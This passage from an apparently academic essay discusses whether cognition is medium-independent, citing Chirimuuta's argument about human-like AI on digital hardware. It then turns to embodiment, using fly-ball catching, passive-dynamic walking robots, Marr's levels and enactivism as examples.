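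Even if goats cannot copy the sheep's code, they could still send the same messages, because a patient shepherd could develop a new code for them. In Marr's terms, the goats would then perform the same computation with a different algorithm. An electronic system might likewise exploit the special properties of silicon to do what brains do with a practical amount of resources. It would not meet Chirimuuta's conditions, which require running the brain's own procedure, but it could still have the same ability.

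### Whether the material enters into the computation

Chirimuuta reports an objection from Zoe Drayson, who thinks this line of criticism misunderstands medium independence. Physical properties of neural tissue, such as its ability to conduct electricity, obviously affect how it processes information. But to compute is to implement a formal system, which has no physical properties. On this view, a computation in neurons is just as medium-independent as one in a laptop.

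Neal Anderson and Piccinini similarly reply that any implementation of a computation depends on its medium, which limits how fast it runs, how much heat it produces and how its parts fit together, but that the same computation can have other implementations. They also argue that many of the properties a computer does not compute with still support the computation, so they are not wasted. They expect many physical properties of the brain to play the same supporting role. Whittington and Dorrell similarly distinguish details that constrain an algorithm from details that merely serve it.

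Chirimuuta asks in return why anyone should think that the brain implements a formal system. Engineers built digital computers to implement formal systems, but brains evolved without any such design. Neuroscientists arrive at computational models by leaving details out, just as forecasters use equations that leave out most of what happens in a storm. Such a model does not show that the brain is carrying out a mathematical procedure, any more than the forecasters' equations show that the storm is solving them.

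Drayson raises a related difficulty for Piccinini's view that computers are mechanisms. The parts of a mechanism are concrete, so a computer's symbols must be concrete rather than abstract to be among its parts, but then they cannot be medium-independent. Piccinini answers that what is medium-independent is a real aspect of the physical parts that different implementations share. If so, that aspect can still have effects, as the length of a Morse signal does.

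These replies count against the claim that efficient brains must perform medium-dependent computations. They do not address the resources another implementation would need, and Chirimuuta observes that a brain's formal system would be of little help if any other implementation needed a data centre the size of Asia. Both sides can be right, since a computation could be independent of its medium in principle but tied to one in practice.

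### What this implies for human-like AI

Chirimuuta infers that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. The term refers here to a system that has the whole range of human capacities, including understanding and consciousness, because it approximates the brain's own algorithms. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may have an alien kind of intelligence. By late 2026, AI systems on digital chips could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. These developments undercut any argument that today's energy bills show a fixed limit on what digital machines can do, but they do not show that anyone could afford to simulate the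 brain's chemistry.

Arguments about whether a machine could be conscious need not settle whether it could perform cognitive functions such as remembering. Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, accepts that a machine without a metabolism could genuinely perceive, learn and remember in a broad sense, but sees no reason to think it would have experiences like ours. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, replies that metabolism's modularity undermines Godfrey-Smith's attempt to ground experience in metabolism. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think consciousness may require a brain-like kind of computation, in which algorithm and material are inseparable. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Milinkovic adds that a new, non-biological material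 might also support it.

### Explaining a function that only one material can support

Suppose that only living tissue could, in practice, have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Explanations of those abilities still might not have to describe living tissue. A large quantum computer could in theory factorize numbers that are far too big for any ordinary computer, but one can explain its answers without describing its parts. To factorize 15, for example, it can use the remainders when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15.

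This explains why the machine outputs "3 and 5", whether it is made of trapped ions or superconducting circuits. Explaining why an ordinary computer would be much slower on much larger numbers requires quantum physics. Similarly, fading and rehearsal could explain why people forget long words, even if only a brain could supply the resources for the rest of human memory.

If Chirimuuta is right, though, no single abstract description will cover everything the brain does. The division between cognitive neuroscience, which mostly ignores cell chemistry, and neurobiology, which studies it, would then be a matter of convenience. Following Haugeland, Chirimuuta gives the example of testing a new drug. Any simulation of the body leaves something out, and researchers can't safely assume that the missing details don't affect whether the drug is toxic. Likewise, a psychologist who is satisfied that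 the phonological loop explains why long words are harder to remember would still need some chemistry to explain why a sedative makes people forget.

An explanation can also need physical detail when the function could run in almost any material. Multiplication is about as medium-independent as a process can be, but explaining why a calculator starts giving wrong answers when its battery runs low requires describing its circuits.

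## What the body contributes to explanation

Some biological facts that help explain behaviour, such as the distance between a person's ears or how fast they can run, are not facts about the brain. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012) note that people have often used "embodiment" trivially, to mean only that intelligence requires a body. They make the more interesting claim that an internal controller, such as a brain, does not produce behaviour on its own. If they are right, an explanation of behaviour could need a good deal of biology but very little neuroscience.

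### Catching a fly ball

A baseball fielder can run to a high ball and arrive just as it comes down. One explanation is that the fielder's brain works out the ball's path and predicts where it will land. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, show how hard this would be, using the example of three balls launched at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. The first lands five metres in front of the fielder, the second where he is standing, and the third five metres behind him. After 0.84 seconds the three paths look almost the same, but by then most competent fielders would already be running the right way.

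In 1968 Seville Chapman pointed out that a fielder could use something simpler. Suppose the ball is coming straight at a fielder who is standing where it will land. Ignore air resistance, and measure height from the fielder's eyes. If the whole flight takes a time T, the ball's height at time t is

y = (g/2) t (T − t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ball moves horizontally at a steady speed v and reaches the fielder at time T, so its horizontal distance from the fielder is

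x = v (T − t)

The fielder looks up at the ball at an angle α, whose tangent is the height divided by the distance. The factor T − t cancels:

tan α = y/x = gt/(2v)

So tan α rises at a constant rate. If v is 20 metres per second, it rises by about 0.25 every second, so the fielder looks up at about 14 degrees after one second and 26 degrees after two. If the ball will land in front of the fielder, tan α rises more and more slowly and then falls, and if it will land behind, tan α rises faster and faster.

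A fielder who runs towards the ball at a steady speed u, and will reach the landing place exactly on time, is always (v + u)(T − t) from the ball, so tan α = gt/(2(v + u)), which also rises at a constant rate. Chapman suggested that fielders catch balls by finding the running speed that keeps this rate constant.

His argument has two problems. Air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%, and real fielders rarely run at a steady speed. McLeod and Dienes give a better reason why the rule works. The definition of the tangent can be rearranged as

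x = y / tan α

If the fielder keeps tan α rising steadily, it will be a positive number when the ball comes down, so x must shrink to zero as y does. For example, if tan α is about 0.75 near the end, a ball three metres above the fielder's eyes is four metres away horizontally, and a ball 30 centimetres above them is 40 centimetres away. This works for any shape of path and any constant rate of increase, as long as the fielder can run fast enough to maintain that rate.

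This explanation includes the ball, the fielder's line of sight and the fielder's running, but no neurons. McLeod and Dienes say that their data don't show how the nervous system keeps the rate constant. Fielders may never compute a tangent, and might instead let their gaze rise more slowly as it gets higher. Human vision is fairly insensitive to acceleration, which could have ruled the explanation out, but other researchers showed that a system with this weakness could still catch as well as people do. This fact about vision therefore constrains the explanation without being part of it.

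### Whether fielders really do this

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled ball catchers, most of them cricketers, running forwards or backwards for balls from a bowling machine. The fielders sped up and slowed down differently for different balls, but they kept the acceleration of tan α close to zero. They were still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to go. When the machine fired the ball higher, so that it took about four seconds to come down instead of three, a fielder covering the same distance ran more slowly. Someone who knew where the ball would land could have got there early and waited.

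The rule also accounts for some mistakes. One fielder started too late for a ball that was going over his head and kept accelerating until it passed out of reach, as the rule predicts if tan α was still rising at an increasing rate. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes balls with so much spin that their paths can loop near the top. Infielders tend to move back and forth under these balls, apparently because the changing angle misleads them.

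Most balls go to one side of the fielder. For these, Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a rival explanation in 1995, that fielders run so that the ball seems to rise in a straight line. To do this, the fielder keeps tan α in proportion to tan β, where β is the angle by which the ball has moved sideways in the fielder's view. Chapman's followers instead treat vertical and sideways movement separately. McLeod, Reed and Dienes combined the rule about elevation with another for how fast the fielder turns to follow the ball, and a simulated fielder using both rules took paths indistinguishable from those of real fielders.

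Fielders would run similar paths to catch an ordinary ball whether they followed either rule or predicted the landing point, so ordinary catches don't easily show which method they use. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) therefore used virtual reality to change the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Twelve baseball and softball players wore headsets and chased simulated balls, some on physically impossible paths, around a space 40 feet square (Brown University, 2010). The players' movements fitted Chapman's rule, but not the straight-line rule or the idea that they predicted the landing point from a mental model of the flight. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), one of whom had proposed the straight-line rule, also cite evidence that fielders keep the acceleration near zero even for very odd flights.

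In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) tested again whether fielders predict where the ball will land, this time by raising or lowering gravity by 10% in virtual reality. Their model estimates the landing point from the changing angles, the ball's size and the strength of gravity, and updates the estimate as the fielder moves. People's paths changed with gravity as this model predicted, and Chapman's rule could not reproduce the pattern even with extra adjustable parameters. The researchers add that the two accounts are almost indistinguishable under normal gravity, which is why Fink and colleagues' results could fit both.

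This is good evidence that people can use what they know about gravity, but the set-up may have encouraged them to predict. The balls landed only three metres away and disappeared for the last tenth of the flight, and participants were told to head for where the ball would land. A fielder who can watch the ball all the way has less need to predict.

*No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) found in simulations that prediction worked better under random noise, while Chapman's rule worked better under air resistance that the prediction did not account for. The rule also covers only part of what fielders do. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people don't use it to judge whether a ball is catchable.

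### Legs that do some of the controlling

In walking, the body can replace part of the controller. Engineers have built two-legged machines, called passive-dynamic walkers, that walk down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or computer. Gravity supplies the energy, and each leg swings forward like a pendulum. The lengths and weights of the legs and the shape of the feet determine the timing of the steps.

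*Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that use the same principle on level ground, with small motors or air-powered muscles in place of the slope. The Cornell robot has an unpowered hip, and knees that swing freely and lock when the leg is straight. When one foot is about to land, a spring in the other ankle pushes off. The control program has 68 lines of code and receives about 20 bits of information per step.

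To compare walkers of different sizes, engineers calculate

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance travelled)

The Cornell robot weighs 12.7 kilograms and uses 11 watts to walk at 0.4 metres per second, which gives a cost of about 0.2. A person's cost is about the same. Collins and colleagues also give figures that count only the mechanical work of the motors or muscles:

| Walker | Cost using all energy | Cost using mechanical work only |
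|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least 0.02 |
| Honda's Asimo (estimated) | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Asimo, which continuously controls the angle of every joint, does about 30 times as much mechanical work as the Cornell robot and uses 16 times as much energy overall, relative to weight and distance travelled. By the same measure, the Delft and MIT robots use more energy overall than Asimo, because one wastes most of the energy in its compressed gas and the other carries a powerful computer. Well-designed legs therefore reduce the work of walking without guaranteeing that the whole robot is efficient.

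The comparison with Asimo is also somewhat unfair because the Cornell robot can only walk forwards. Even at its best, it walked successfully on only about 30% of attempts. It is safer to conclude, as Collins and colleagues do, that steady human walking might need only simple control, and that the sequence of joint movements may owe as much to the shape of the body as to the nervous system. An explanation of why the knee straightens when it does might therefore depend more on facts about the shin than on facts about the motor cortex.

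In *The brain has a body* (1997), the biologist Hillel Chiel and the cognitive scientist Randall Beer had already argued for a general version of this idea. They objected that studies of adaptive behaviour usually focused on neurons and circuits. Sense organs filter what reaches the nervous system, and muscles and limbs filter what comes out of it, so the same nerve signal can produce different movements in different bodies. Chiel and Beer treated the nervous system, body and environment as one coupled system, in which each part continually affects the others. By 2009, in *The Brain in Its Body*, Chiel, Ting and colleagues could describe the importance of these interactions as widely recognized.

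The fielder is an example of such a system, because the angle of the ball affects how fast the fielder runs, and running changes the angle. Someone who knows that fielders speed up or slow down to keep tan α rising steadily still needs to know the path of the ball to predict where a fielder will go.

### What this does to Marr's levels

Marr recommended starting from the task, but the body can affect what needs computing. A spectator who has to point to where a ball will land before it comes down needs to calculate the landing point. A fielder who can run while watching the ball has an easier option, so a researcher who ignored running might wrongly describe the task of catching as calculating a landing point.

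Brette makes a similar point about hearing in *Marr's levels of analysis and embodied approaches*. An engineer might calculate the delay between a sound's arrival at the two ears for each direction, then have the system convert delays back into directions. But the delays depend on the shape of the listener's head, which varies between people, so it is implausible that everyone's brain has the right conversion built in. Brette concludes that the algorithm has to take account of the body, which Marr's scheme would put with the hardware. He proposes redefining the computational level so that the task is, for example, to predict how one's own movements will change what one senses.

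This is a sensible change, and it keeps most of Marr's framework. We can still ask what a fielder has to achieve, what rule they follow, and how neurons carry it out. The formula for the delay already included the head's width, so a computational account of hearing could never leave out the body completely. But researchers can no longer treat the body as a detail to fill in after they have settled the task.

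Passive walkers raise a different problem, because it is hard to say what algorithm straightens their knees. Equations can describe the swinging leg, but the leg doesn't follow them as a program follows instructions. Marr's middle question, about the algorithm, may have no useful answer for that part of walking. It still has one for the Cornell robot's ankles, because a short program controls them.

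### Whether another body would do

In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), Lawrence Shapiro attacks the common assumption that a mind like ours could exist in almost any sort of body. Humans judge depth partly by comparing the images from two eyes, and locate sounds partly by comparing what reaches each ear. Procedures like these work only with the right sort of body, so Shapiro argues that someone who knew enough about a mind should be able to predict things about its body.

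The delay formula illustrates his claim. Suppose we find that an animal treats a delay of 0.29 milliseconds as a sound 30 degrees to the side, and that it is usually right. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between its ears:

d = c × delay / sin θ = 343 × 0.00029 / 0.5 ≈ 0.2 m

We have worked out the width of the animal's head from a fact about how it interprets sound.

Andy Clark accepts that the body matters, but argued in 2008 that it may matter only because of the role it plays. If something else could play the same role, a creature with a different body could have the same kind of mind. For example, if a robot's ears were 0.1 metres apart, a sound at 30 degrees would reach one ear about 0.15 milliseconds after the other. If a circuit doubled every delay before passing it on, the rest of the robot's processing could be just like that of an animal with ears 0.2 metres apart. Someone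 who studied only that processing would wrongly conclude that the robot's head was 0.2 metres wide.

Like Putnam, Clark identifies mental processes by what they do, but he thinks their steps can include activity outside the brain, such as moving the eyes, running towards a ball, or using a notebook.

The example of catching fly balls seems to support Clark's view. According to *Embodied bounded rationality* (Gallagher, Viale and Gallese, 2023), several species that run or fly use a similar rule to catch prey, guided by senses that include vision and echolocation. Höfer and colleagues also mention a wheeled robot that used Chapman's rule to catch a balloon. Using the rule requires a way to track the angle and a way to move, but not human eyes or legs.

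The walking robots are closer to what Shapiro has in mind. The Cornell team tried feet with various curves and degrees of stiffness, and only one combination worked. They also copied the proportions of human thighs and shins, which seemed to matter, but they made the legs out of metal. Like a corkscrew, a leg needs a suitable shape and strength but could be made of several materials.

Shapiro and Clark may therefore each be right about different abilities, but how finely we describe an ability also matters. Many bodies could locate a sound to within 20 degrees, but far fewer would make the same errors as a human listener, including confusing sounds in front with sounds behind, unless someone built those errors in. People's trouble remembering long words raises the same issue. On the loop account, a creature that could say the words much faster might have less trouble. But people can rehearse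 silently, so their trouble may depend on how quickly they can plan speech rather than how quickly they can move their mouths.

### Life as the source of goals

Enactivists go further than Shapiro. Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo trace cognition to the way living things maintain themselves. A cell takes in material and uses it to rebuild the membrane and the chemistry that make the cell possible. If this stops, the cell dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for a cell, whereas nothing is good or bad for a stone. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar counts as food only because of what the bacterium needs to stay alive.

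In 2005 Di Paolo pointed out that self-maintenance alone makes a system either alive or dead, and doesn't explain how it could treat one situation as better than another while it is still alive. He therefore added a requirement that the organism can detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. For enactivists, this ability to respond to what matters is the beginning of cognition, and more complex minds develop from it. The view differs from the arguments about running cognition in other materials, because a non-living system that copied all our abilities would still lack needs of its own unless it also had to maintain itself.

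This is a plausible account of why organisms have goals, but it contributes much less to explaining particular abilities. Two fielders can both be alive and equally keen to catch a ball, yet one may be much better at it, and what they share can't explain that difference. An enactivist could answer that they have learned different patterns of moving and looking. That is probably true, but then those patterns explain the difference. The robot that caught a balloon followed the same sort of pattern without having to keep itself alive.

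Memory and planning are even harder to explain for enactivists who want to do without mental representations. A fielder can keep looking at the ball, but someone remembering a phone number has nothing to look at. In *Ecological-Enactive Scientific Cognition*, Rolla and Novaes try to narrow this gap by arguing that scientists often think about absent things by handling models, which are physical objects designed for human bodies to work with. Even abstract thought would then depend partly on looking and manipulating. They accept that science also involves language and sophisticated inference. Their argument applies best to someone holding a plastic model of a molecule, and less well to someone silently repeating a phone number with their eyes closed, who has no model to handle.
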